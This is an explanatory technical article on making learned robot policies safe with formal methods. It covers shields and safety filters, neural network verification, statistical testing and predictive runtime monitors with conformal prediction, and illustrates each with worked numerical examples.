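# Checking the actions of learned robot policies with formal methods: runtime monitors, shields and safety filters

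## Robot policies that output probabilities, and the layer that checks them

A robot policy is the software that turns sensor readings into motor commands. In many modern robots, the policy is a neural network trained on recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. It outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the software draws a proposed action at random from that distribution. Nobody can yet prove that a large network of this kind is safe in general, so engineers place a safety layer between the policy and the motors. This layer checks the proposed action against a model of the robot and its surroundings, then passes on an executed action, which may be the same action or a safer one.

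Much of the mathematics behind these checks comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with specifying exactly what a system must do and proving whether it does. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers developed these methods for safety-critical software, then applied them to robot controllers without learned parts, and later to neural networks. The resulting tools include runtime monitors, which watch execution and raise an alarm but do not choose the action. A shield blocks or replaces actions, and engineers compute it from a logical rule and a model with discrete states. A safety filter does a similar job for continuous commands such as velocities. Checking a learned policy with these tools resembles the older Simplex architecture of control engineering, which pairs an untrusted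 controller with a trusted backup.

### How a policy produces an action

Given an observation $o$ (camera images, joint angles) and an instruction $g$, the policy defines a distribution $\pi(a \mid o, g)$ over actions $a$. The robot's software samples an action from this distribution.

With a discrete list of actions, the network gives each action $i$ a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

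$$\pi(i \mid o, g) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, a policy might score three actions for a robot rolling towards a wall: 0 for braking, 1 for coasting and 3 for accelerating. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 4.2%, 11.4% and 84.4%. About one draw in six will be braking or coasting.

Large policies can do the same for continuous motion by dividing it into discrete values. According to *HeiSD* (2026), vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions, typically divide the range of each action dimension into 256 equal bins and predict the bin by classification. For a wheel speed between −1 and 1 m/s, each bin is about 0.8 cm/s wide. OpenVLA, an openly available model, predicts seven dimensions in sequence, each conditioned on the values already drawn.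 The probability of the whole action is the product of the seven conditional probabilities.

Other policies generate continuous numbers directly. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, start from a block of pure Gaussian noise in the shape of an action sequence. A network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the current sequence $A^k$ given the observation $O$, the software subtracts part of it and adds a little fresh noise, and the cycle repeats until a clean sequence $A^0$ remains:

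$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O, A^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ set the size of each correction and of the added noise. A distribution is useful when more than one action is good in the same state. In the paper's example, a robot arm pushing a block can go round it to the left or to the right, and both routes are good. A network that output the average of the two would steer into the block. The diffusion policy learned both routes and committed to one in each run.

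Flow matching, now common in large robot models, replaces the noisy correction steps with a smooth path. During training, the software mixes a demonstrated sequence $x_0$ with noise $\varepsilon$ along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\varepsilon$, and the network learns the velocity $\varepsilon - x_0$ of that line. To act, the software draws fresh noise at $t=1$ and follows the learned velocity back to $t=0$. This takes only a few steps, four in *ScaleVLA* (2026) and five in *${\pi}_{0.7}$* (2026). *${\pi}_{0.7}$* outputs an action chunk of 50 future actions, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before it takes up a new chunk. At 50 commands a second, that is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of motion from a single random draw, long enough for the surroundings to change. To react within that time, a safety layer has to check the individual actions and not just approve the chunk when it arrives.

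### Sampling, the world and perception

The outcome of a robot's next move is uncertain because the policy samples its action at random, the world can respond in different ways, and the robot can misperceive its surroundings.

The random draw alone can decide whether a task succeeds. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) reports that in a simulated tool-hanging task, a flow policy succeeded in 76% of single attempts, and at least once in eight attempts from every one of 100 starting states. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$*, traced part of this variation to the average of the starting noise over the steps of a chunk. This average is rarely exactly zero, and it pushes the whole motion in its own direction, largely regardless of what the camera shows. Across three VLA models, the cosine similarity between the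 average and the shift in the action was between 0.87 and 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. After they trained one of the models to resist the effect and removed the average from the noise before each draw, its success rate on real robots rose from 40% to 68%.

Some random inputs matter less. *De-Diffusing WAMs* (2026) examined policies that also generate video and found that changing the noise behind the video moved average success by at most 2.4 percentage points, although single episodes could still flip between success and failure. Repeated draws can agree with each other and still miss much of what a network can output. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that, for a fixed observation, the sampler in such a model is a deterministic function of the starting noise. In one recorded scene, 64 random starts all ended about 6 cm from the target, but a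 deliberate search over the noise found a start that reached it. Such searches tend to end at noise far larger than a Gaussian draw would practically ever give, so the result is little help in estimating how often the robot would move that way.

Sampling is the easiest of the three for a safety layer to handle, because it is finished before the layer acts and the layer receives definite numbers. The outcome of the action is still uncertain, and the standard model for that uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a function $P(s, a, s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this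 with a delivery drone on a grid, in a wind from the southwest. If the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the cell to the north with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it diagonally into a building.

Perception is another source of error, because the layer may check actions against a wrong estimate of the robot's state. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that cameras, joint encoders and touch sensors run at different rates with different noise and delay, and that an arm reaching for an object may hide it from the camera. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, describe two ways to track this uncertainty, as a probability distribution over the robot's possible states or as the set of all of them. Most of the theory, however, assumes that the robot's state is known exactly.

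### Stating the rule, and the states from which the robot can keep it

A formal check needs a rule that leaves no room for interpretation. Linear temporal logic, the usual language for such rules, starts from simple statements that are true or false in each state, such as "collided", and joins them with "and", "or" and "not" and with operators about time. As Manganaris and colleagues define them, "always" ($\Box$) requires a statement to hold now and at every later moment, "eventually" ($\Diamond$) requires it to hold now or at some later moment, and "until" ($\mathcal{U}$) requires one statement to hold up to the moment when another becomes true. The basic rule for a mobile robot is

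$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{collided}$$

or "always not collided". It is a safety property, a demand that something bad never happens. Some safety properties involve deadlines. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, give the example that whenever one signal rises, a second has to rise within the next five time steps.

A robot that has not yet failed may already be unable to avoid failure. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid a crash. They therefore distinguish the failure set, the states the robot must never enter, from the safe set, the states from which some available behaviour avoids failure from then on. Formally, a safe set $\Omega$ contains no failure state, and from every state in $\Omega$ at least one action keeps the next state in $\Omega$. A behaviour that always picks such an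 action can serve as the fallback, which takes over when the layer rejects a proposed action. For wheeled robots, the fallback is often braking to a stop.

A safe set can be too small to be useful. A robot that never moves won't collide with stationary objects, but Hsu and colleagues note that its owner may return it. A larger safe set lets the layer leave more of the policy's behaviour unchanged, a quality known as permissiveness.

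### A robot, a wall and three possible actions

The layer runs in a loop. The sensors supply an estimate of the state, and the policy proposes an action. The layer computes the next state that action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the layer passes the action on. Otherwise, it sends the fallback or another safe action. The robot moves, and the loop repeats.

The robot from the softmax example moves at 1 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s², and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. It is 0.4 m from the wall. A robot at speed $v$ needs $v^2/(2 \times 2) = v^2/4$ metres to stop, so its safe set is all states where the distance $d$ to the wall is at least $v^2/4$.

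Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². In 0.1 seconds the robot covers $0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.105$ m and reaches 1.1 m/s. Stopping from there takes $1.21/4 = 0.3025$ m. The total is 0.4075 m, which is 7.5 mm more than the distance to the wall, so the robot would hit the wall at about 0.17 m/s under full braking. If it coasts instead, it covers 0.1 m and then needs 0.25 m to stop, for a total of 0.35 m. The layer must therefore block acceleration but may allow coasting. One step later, the robot is 0.3 m from the wall and still moving at 1 m/s. Coasting would again need 0.35 m, so the layer must now brake. If it keeps braking, the robot stops 5 cm from the wall.

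The policy gave acceleration a probability of 84.4%, but the layer would have rejected it at 1% or 99.9% too, because its calculation does not use that number. *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a 2026 review by Barak Or, the head of a company called STATE16, states as a formula that a high likelihood under the model does not imply authorisation to act. The layer can handle the rejected draw in several ways. Heck and colleagues remove the unsafe actions from the distribution and rescale the rest, which here gives coasting 73% and braking 27%. Drawing again until a safe action comes up gives the same odds. With diffusion or flow matching, where the probability of an action chunk has no simple formula, the layer can work on the drawn action alone.

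The layer doesn't need to inspect the network, as a short induction shows. Suppose the robot is in the safe set. The layer lets a proposed action through only if every next state its model allows is also in the safe set. Otherwise it uses the fallback, which by definition keeps the robot there. The robot is therefore still in the safe set after the step, and the same argument applies to every later step. This argument doesn't depend on the policy's weights, training data or probabilities. Heck and colleagues accordingly define a shield as a function of the history and the proposed choice, independent of the policy. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves that a filter of this type can enforce a temporal-logic rule under any task policy.

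The main attraction of checking actions one at a time is that it doesn't require proving properties of the policy network itself. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), tools for such proofs remain effective only for small networks with few inputs, while *ScaleVLA* describes a policy with 552 billion parameters. These models generate actions by token prediction or denoising, and neither method inherently respects joint limits, contact stability or collision margins, according to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026).

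The price is that everything now rests on the layer's own model and measurements. In the example, coasting leaves a margin of 5 cm. A distance sensor that reads 6 cm too far uses it up, and so does a delay of 0.06 seconds between measurement and motion. Or includes such terms in a stopping-distance formula,

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\text{brake}}} + d_{\text{margin}}$$

where $\tau$ is the delay from perception to control. A warehouse robot at 1.2 m/s with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 m/s² and an added margin of 0.2 m, needs 0.95 m. If a pallet blocks the view and the robot can vouch for only 0.8 m of free floor, it should not proceed, however sensible the proposed motion looks.

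### What sort of guarantee, and for how long

The braking check gives a worst-case guarantee: the robot never collides, for every disturbance within stated bounds. Hsu and colleagues write the disturbance at step $k$ as $d_k$ and require safety for all values of $d_k$ in a bounded set. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s² where the model assumed at least 2, the guarantee is void. A probabilistic guarantee replaces the bounds with a distribution and accepts a small chance of failure. For an MDP the usual form is

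$$\Pr(\Diamond\,\text{bad}) \le \nu$$

so that the probability of ever reaching a bad state stays below a risk threshold $\nu$. Failures can then happen even when every assumption holds. Hsu and colleagues consider that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner and much less so for a car, where rare, extreme events are the ones that matter and are easily lost in a small percentage.

A statistical guarantee is based on repeated trials. If a robot completes 300 independent runs without a collision, we can be 95% confident that its collision rate is below about 1% per run, because a robot with a higher rate would complete all 300 without one less than 5% of the time. The guarantee requires no model of the robot, but it holds only for conditions like those of the test, and showing that a collision rate is very low takes a very large number of trials. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional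 safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate that an automated vehicle meets the standard commonly required.

With probabilistic guarantees it also matters a great deal whether the number applies to one step or to the whole run. Suppose a layer keeps the risk of a violation at 0.0001 per step, which sounds strict, and the robot takes 20 steps a second. An hour has 72,000 steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting through all of them is

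$$(1 - 0.0001)^{72{,}000} \approx e^{-7.2} \approx 0.0007$$

which makes a violation 99.9% likely. After one minute the risk is already 11%, and after ten minutes 70%. To hold the risk for the hour to 1%, the layer would have to keep each step below about 0.00000014.

Independence between steps is a strong assumption. Suppose one robot in 10,000 leaves the factory with a defect that makes it break the rule at every step, while the others never break it. The average risk per step is again 0.0001, but the risk for the whole hour is also 0.0001. Real robots presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, and the per-step risk alone isn't enough to determine where. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) starts from the probability of staying safe over a whole period and derives a condition that a controller can check at each moment. Könighofer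 and colleagues point out in their 2025 article that, given unlimited time, an event with a tiny probability at every step will eventually happen, so a shield that had to rule it out forever would be almost as restrictive as a worst-case one. Designers therefore often limit the guarantee to a finite number of steps, such as the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery.

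## Proving properties of the policy network before deployment

Neural network verification analyses the policy itself before the robot goes into service. A program called a verifier examines the network's weights and tries to prove that no input from a given set leads to a forbidden output. If the proof succeeds, the robot can skip the run-time check for those inputs. Verification requires access to the weights, whereas a safety layer can treat the policy as a black box because it checks each action as it comes.

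### Bounding the outputs for a set of inputs

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise verification, which concerns a single decision, from multi-step verification, which also covers what happens afterwards. A step-wise problem consists of a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of forbidden outputs $Y$. In the survey's example, a mobile robot has an obstacle straight ahead. $X$ contains all lidar readings within a small distance of the true one, to allow for sensor noise, and the robot must not choose "forward" for any of them. A verifier can search $X$ for a counterexample, an input whose output lies in $Y$. It can also compute a set that is certain to contain every output for $X$. If that set doesn't overlap $Y$, no input in $X$ can produce a forbidden output.

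A very small network is enough to show the calculation. It has one sensor reading $x$, which rises as an obstacle gets closer, one hidden unit $z$ and two scores:

$$z = \max(0,\ x - 0.5), \qquad \text{forward} = 1 - 3z, \qquad \text{turn} = 0.1 + 2z$$

Suppose the reading lies in [0.7, 0.9]. Then $z$ lies in [0.2, 0.4], the "forward" score in [−0.2, 0.4] and the "turn" score in [0.5, 0.9]. The lower bound on the "turn" score (0.5) is above the upper bound on the "forward" score (0.4), so "turn" has the higher score for every reading in the range.

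Interval arithmetic of this kind can also fail to prove a true property. Suppose there is a third action, "reverse", with a score of $2z - 0.2$. Its score is always exactly 0.3 below that of "turn", but its interval is [0.2, 0.6], which overlaps with [0.5, 0.9], because the calculation treats the two scores as if they varied independently. Splitting the input range separates the intervals. For readings in [0.7, 0.8], "reverse" scores at most 0.4 and "turn" at least 0.5, and for readings in [0.8, 0.9] the figures are 0.6 and 0.7. Another solution is to carry the scores through the network as linear expressions in $z$, since subtracting one expression from the other gives the difference of 0.3.

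### Why the problem is hard, and how verifiers cope

Most networks that verifiers can handle use the function $\max(0, \cdot)$, known as a ReLU. A ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. If the input can be positive or negative, the verifier has to allow for both cases, so $n$ such units can produce up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 units. Marzari and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-hard, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

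Practical tools rely on most cases being easier than the worst case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN finished first of seven tools. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, which splits a problem only where the bounds are too loose to settle it.

Suppose the reading in the small network could lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.9]. The input to the ReLU then runs from −0.1 to 0.4, so the unit may be on or off. The tool uses the straight line between the two ends of the graph as an upper bound. This line has a slope of 0.8 and is at most 0.08 too high. The lower bound is a line whose slope can be anything from 0 to 1, and the tool adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bounds as tight as possible. If the bounds are still too loose to prove the property, the tool splits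 the problem into one branch where the unit is off and another where it is on. The unit is exactly linear in each branch, so it no longer adds any approximation error. The tool drops every branch in which it has proved the property and keeps splitting the others, many at a time on a graphics processor. The number of branches can still double with every split.

### Following the robot over many steps

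A policy can choose a harmless-looking action at every step and still end up in a collision. Multi-step verification therefore needs a model of the robot as well as the network. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, write it as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k), w_k)$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $\pi(x_k)$ the policy's command and $w_k$ a disturbance within known bounds. The verifier starts from a set of initial states, bounds the commands the network can give there, bounds the next states, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a failure state, the robot is safe for that number of steps.

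The bounds tend to loosen with every step. For example, a robot starts up to 1 m to either side of the centre of a corridor. At offset $x$, its policy commands a move of $u = -x/2$, so the next offset is $x + u$. After ten steps the robot is within 1 mm of the centre. A verifier that bounds $x$ and $u$ separately gets [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and about ±58 m after ten. Better tools represent sets in a form that keeps the link between state and command. They still have to enclose tilted or curved sets in simpler shapes, and each enclosure adds states that the robot cannot reach. The next step then starts from this larger set. Manganaris and colleagues identify this "wrapping effect" as a major source of error in early tools. Nath and colleagues note that bounding several steps in one calculation gives tighter results but takes more computation.

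The benchmarks in this field are accordingly small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition for closed-loop verification, in which four tools worked on 12 problems. In one problem, the tools check whether a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. Its adaptive cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons each. In another, a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons must steer a simple vehicle to a target within ten seconds, from a starting area 0.05 units wide in each direction. According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that propagate sets have mostly succeeded in small simulations of simplified cars, quadrotors and similar systems.

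### Policies that sample their actions

The proof for the small network showed that "turn" always has the highest score. If the robot samples from a softmax over the two original actions, the probability of "forward" depends on the gap between the scores:

$$\pi(\text{forward} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{turn} - \text{forward}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,5z - 0.9}}$$

At $z = 0.4$ the gap is 1.1 and the probability of "forward" is 25%. At $z = 0.2$ the gap is only 0.1 and the probability rises to 47.5%, although the proof is correct. Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so for a policy that samples its actions, the useful property to prove is an upper limit on the probability of the bad action. To keep "forward" below 1%, the gap would have to be at least $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ for every reading in the range.

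Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured the difference over whole episodes. They weighted each transition of the environment by the policy's probability of choosing the action that causes it:

$$P_\pi(s, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s, a, s')$$

If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads from state A to state B with probability 0.2, this adds 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state, then computed the probability of a collision. In a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, it was 0 if the player always took the policy's most likely action and 1 if the player sampled actions from the policy's probabilities. The calculation had no time limit, so even rare mistakes could make an eventual collision certain, and the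 result doesn't show how soon it would happen. In a grid world with moving obstacles and a limit of 100 steps, the collision probability was 0.84 either way. The method only queries the network, so the network's size doesn't limit it, but it needs a finite list of states and actions and a policy without memory. Including all sampled actions in Crazy Climber raised the number of states from 8,192 to 40,960 and the time taken from about two and a half minutes to 22 minutes.

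*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles continuous states by grouping similar ones into regions and computing a lower and an upper bound on each action's probability within a region. For readings in [0.7, 0.9], the bounds for "forward" would be 0.25 and 0.475. The method then finds the highest probability of failure within $k$ steps that is consistent with these bounds, which gives an upper bound on the true probability. If the small robot hits the obstacle only after choosing "forward" twice in a row, and the reading stays in the range, the upper bound for two steps is $0.475^2 \approx 0.23$. Large regions can make the bounds too wide to be useful, so the method splits regions where the uncertainty is greatest.

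Other probabilistic verifiers start from a distribution over the inputs. If all readings in [0.7, 0.9] are equally likely, the average probability of "forward" is about 36%, compared with 47.5% in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues describe PT-LiRPA, which adds probabilistic reasoning to linear bounds to put an upper limit on the chance of an unsafe action within a region of inputs. Accepting a small probability of error makes the problem easier, but networks with many inputs can still be too hard for these tools to verify. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) notes that a probabilistic form of branch-and-bound takes exponential time in high dimensions, and that another tool, ProbStar, works only with ReLU networks.

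### Verification by repeated trials

Trials avoid the analysis of the network altogether. The rule that 300 clean runs put the failure rate below about 1% follows from the probability $(1-p)^n$ that a robot with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure. In general, showing that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$ takes about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

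trials without a failure. At 95% confidence, a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials and a rate of one in a million about three million. The calculation is the same for any architecture, and it covers sampling too, provided that each trial uses fresh random draws.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, built such tests into training. They trained a controller in simulation for a limited region of starting states, then tested it on newly sampled scenarios. They added the scenarios in which it failed to the training set, and enlarged the region when it passed. The final regions were 6 times as large as mathematically certified ones for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The controllers did better than the alternatives on physical hardware, but the statistical guarantee applies only to the simulated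 distribution of starting states and disturbances, over a fixed number of steps.

A policy can pass all its tests and still be unsafe. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, selected the five best of more than 250 policies trained for a simple navigation task. None of the five had a collision in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs that led each of them to take unsafe actions. Such inputs may never occur in practice, so on their own they are weak evidence about the collision rate. But 100 clean trials only exclude rates above about 3%, and in a further evaluation the five policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. At a rate of 0.6% per trial, a robot completes 100 trials without a collision more than half the time.

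### What verifiers can handle in 2026

A network's size alone is a poor guide to whether a verifier will succeed. The benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues list range from an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters and five inputs to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the classifier's properties allow only one pixel to change. Another benchmark uses two vision transformers with no more than 76,000 parameters each. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately limited them to two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of images correctly. Marzari and colleagues consider α,β-CROWN ready for reinforcement learning policies with feedforward, convolutional or recurrent networks, but not for transformers. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit for networks in a control loop at a few hundred neurons.

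Policies that generate motion from camera images are far too complex to verify this way. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bounds loosen at each layer of a large visual encoder, until the resulting set of actions is too wide to be useful. A large denoising network has the same problem, and a diffusion policy runs it several times for each action chunk. Transformers add attention, which is not piecewise linear and mixes information from inputs of varying length. The inputs are also hard to specify, since nobody can write down the set of all images that show, for example, a person in front of the robot. Two of the competition's benchmarks avoid this problem by using a second network to generate the camera image from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle. The verifier can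 then bound those numbers instead of thousands of pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

Researchers therefore verify smaller parts of the system. Huang and colleagues leave out the visual encoder and propagate sets only through the small flow-matching policy behind it, which they train to keep its output bounds narrow. They then measure how much a shifted camera changes the robot's actions. They record the largest change in each of $n$ test runs and use the $k$-th smallest of these values as a limit, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, this is the 95th smallest. In a new run with a randomly shifted camera, the change stays within this limit with at least 95% probability. Their training reduced the limit without harming task performance in simulated manipulation. But the limit applies only to the change in the action,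 and the original action may itself be unsafe.

Nath and colleagues don't verify the large planner itself. They train a single controller of at most 100 neurons to follow many different plans, then sample plans from the planner. For each sampled plan, a verifier bounds where the robot can go under this controller, given a set of starting positions and disturbances. Plans that pass this check form a library from which the robot selects. This gives a worst-case guarantee for plans in the library, which can come from diffusion, flow-matching or vision-language models, but not for other plans. The team tested the method on a real wheeled robot.

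### Certifying some inputs and shielding the rest

Because none of their navigation policies was safe for all inputs, Corsi and colleagues used verification to decide where a shield was needed. Their shield, computed from temporal-logic rules, prevented all collisions in the Particle World task. But running it at every step made an episode take 31 to 40 times as much computing time, though it changed only 5 to 11% of the actions.

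Corsi and colleagues began by dividing the input space into safe and unsafe regions. Finding all unsafe inputs exactly is even harder than finding one. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, while a sampling method called ε-ProVe found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.65 seconds. Corsi and colleagues used ε-ProVe to split the input space into boxes and identify those that looked safe, then checked each of these boxes with an exact verifier, Marabou. This left an average of about 60,000 unsafe boxes. Searching this list at every step would have used up much of the time saved, so they merged the boxes into fewer, larger ones. The merged boxes include some safe inputs, for which the shield runs unnecessarily.

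In Particle World, the shield then ran on 29 to 45% of steps, and an episode took 13 to 22 times as much computing time as without a shield. The proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy, but they had to be done only once, before deployment. In the second task, a robot had to find its way through an unknown arena using its own sensors. Computing time with the shield fell from 4.4 to 4.8 times the unshielded time to 1.5 to 3.6 times. The shield ran on less than 4% of steps for three of the five policies and on more than half for the other two. To save time, the team left out Marabou in this task, so the guarantee for the unshielded regions is only probabilistic.

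A proof that a dangerous action never has the highest score in some region justifies switching off the shield there only if the robot always takes the highest-scoring action. If the robot samples its actions, as in the softmax example, the shield has to keep running unless the verifier shows that the probability of the dangerous action is acceptably low.

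## Runtime monitors that detect unsafe behaviour

Engineers can monitor a robot as it runs even when its policy is too large to verify. A runtime monitor computes a number from the robot's states, observations or proposed actions and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. Some monitors check a written rule, while others learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when a run begins to differ from them.

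### From a rule to a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends temporal logic to measured quantities such as distances and speeds. As Manganaris and colleagues define it, each basic statement compares a function of the state with a threshold, $\mu(s) \ge c$, and each temporal operator applies to a stated time interval. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest person, the rule "stay at least 0.3 m from people for the next two seconds" becomes

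$$\Box_{[0,2]}\,(d \ge 0.3)$$

STL also gives each trajectory a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if the trajectory breaks it. For a basic statement, the robustness is $\mu(s) - c$. "Always" takes the minimum over the interval and "eventually" takes the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

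Suppose a robot passes a person and measures distances of 0.80, 0.55, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.60 m at half-second intervals. Subtracting 0.3 m gives margins of 0.50, 0.25, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.30 m. The robustness is the smallest of these, 0.08 m. If the third distance had been 0.28 m, the robustness would have been −0.02 m.

The result depends on how often the robot measures the distance. If the robot and the person can approach each other at 1 m/s, the distance could shrink from 0.38 m to 0.15 m and return to 0.42 m between two measurements, and the monitor would still compute a robustness of 0.08 m.

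### Why a monitor needs a forecast

A monitor that uses only past measurements returns a negative value only after the robot has broken the rule, and a violation can become unavoidable while the value is still positive. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.3 m from people. It is moving at 0.8 m/s towards a person who is standing still, and it can brake at 2 m/s². At a distance of 0.4 m the margin is still 0.1 m, but the robot needs 0.16 m to stop, so it will end up 0.24 m from the person even if it brakes immediately.

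A predictive monitor forecasts the rest of the trajectory and computes the robustness of the forecast. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) notes that checking only the past can be inconclusive, because the robot may still satisfy or break the rule, and that forecasts allow a faster verdict. A simple forecast for the approaching robot assumes constant velocity. When the robot is 0.9 m from the person, the forecast places it 0.1 m away one second later, which gives a robustness of −0.2 m. An alarm at this point leaves plenty of room to brake.

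Forecasts of people's movements are often wrong, however. The monitor therefore needs a safety margin that reflects the size of its own errors.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives this margin from past errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Engineers first record $n$ calibration runs, during which the monitor repeatedly forecasts the robustness for the next few seconds. For each run $i$, they calculate $R_i$, the largest amount by which a forecast exceeded the actual robustness. Forecasts that are too low make the monitor too cautious but don't hide a violation.

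Now the robot starts a new run with an unknown error $R_{n+1}$. The method assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when all the errors are sorted by size. If $R_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest calibration error and there are no ties, then

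$$\Pr\left(R_{n+1} \le R_{(k)}\right) = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

To make this probability at least $1-\alpha$, the engineers choose $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, the same rule that Huang and colleagues used for the effect of a shifted camera. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$. Of the 100 equally likely places for the new error, 95 are below the 95th smallest calibration error.

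With 19 runs, $k$ is 19, so the bound is the largest error. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) set its alarm thresholds this way, using 19 successful runs per task. With fewer than 19 runs, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no finite bound exists at the 5% level.

Suppose the 95th smallest error is 0.12 m. The monitor subtracts 0.12 m from each forecast and raises an alarm if the result is negative. A forecast of 0.18 m leaves 0.06 m and causes no alarm, while a forecast of 0.08 m leaves −0.04 m and causes one. If the robot breaks the rule without an alarm, some forecast must have been more than 0.12 m too high, which happens in at most 5% of runs.

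The 5% is a share of all runs, not of the runs with a violation. If the robot breaks the rule in 2% of runs, the monitor could miss every violation and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee is also an average over situations. If 90% of runs take place in open corridors and 10% at blind corners, the bound could hold in every corridor run but only half of the corner runs, since $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent calibration runs, the coverage of a given bound typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

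Exchangeability fails when conditions change, for example when the robot moves to a busier building. The monitor can also cause the change. If the robot slows down after each alarm, people will walk around it differently, so calibration runs without a monitor no longer represent how people move around the robot. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses changed conditions in general.

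### Adjusting the margin during operation

Adaptive conformal inference does without exchangeability by correcting the margin as the robot works. It replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a value $\alpha_t$ and updates it whenever the outcome of a forecast becomes known:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the forecast error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each exceedance lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.95 percentage points, which widens the margin. Each forecast within the bound raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.05 points, so it takes 19 of them to offset one exceedance.

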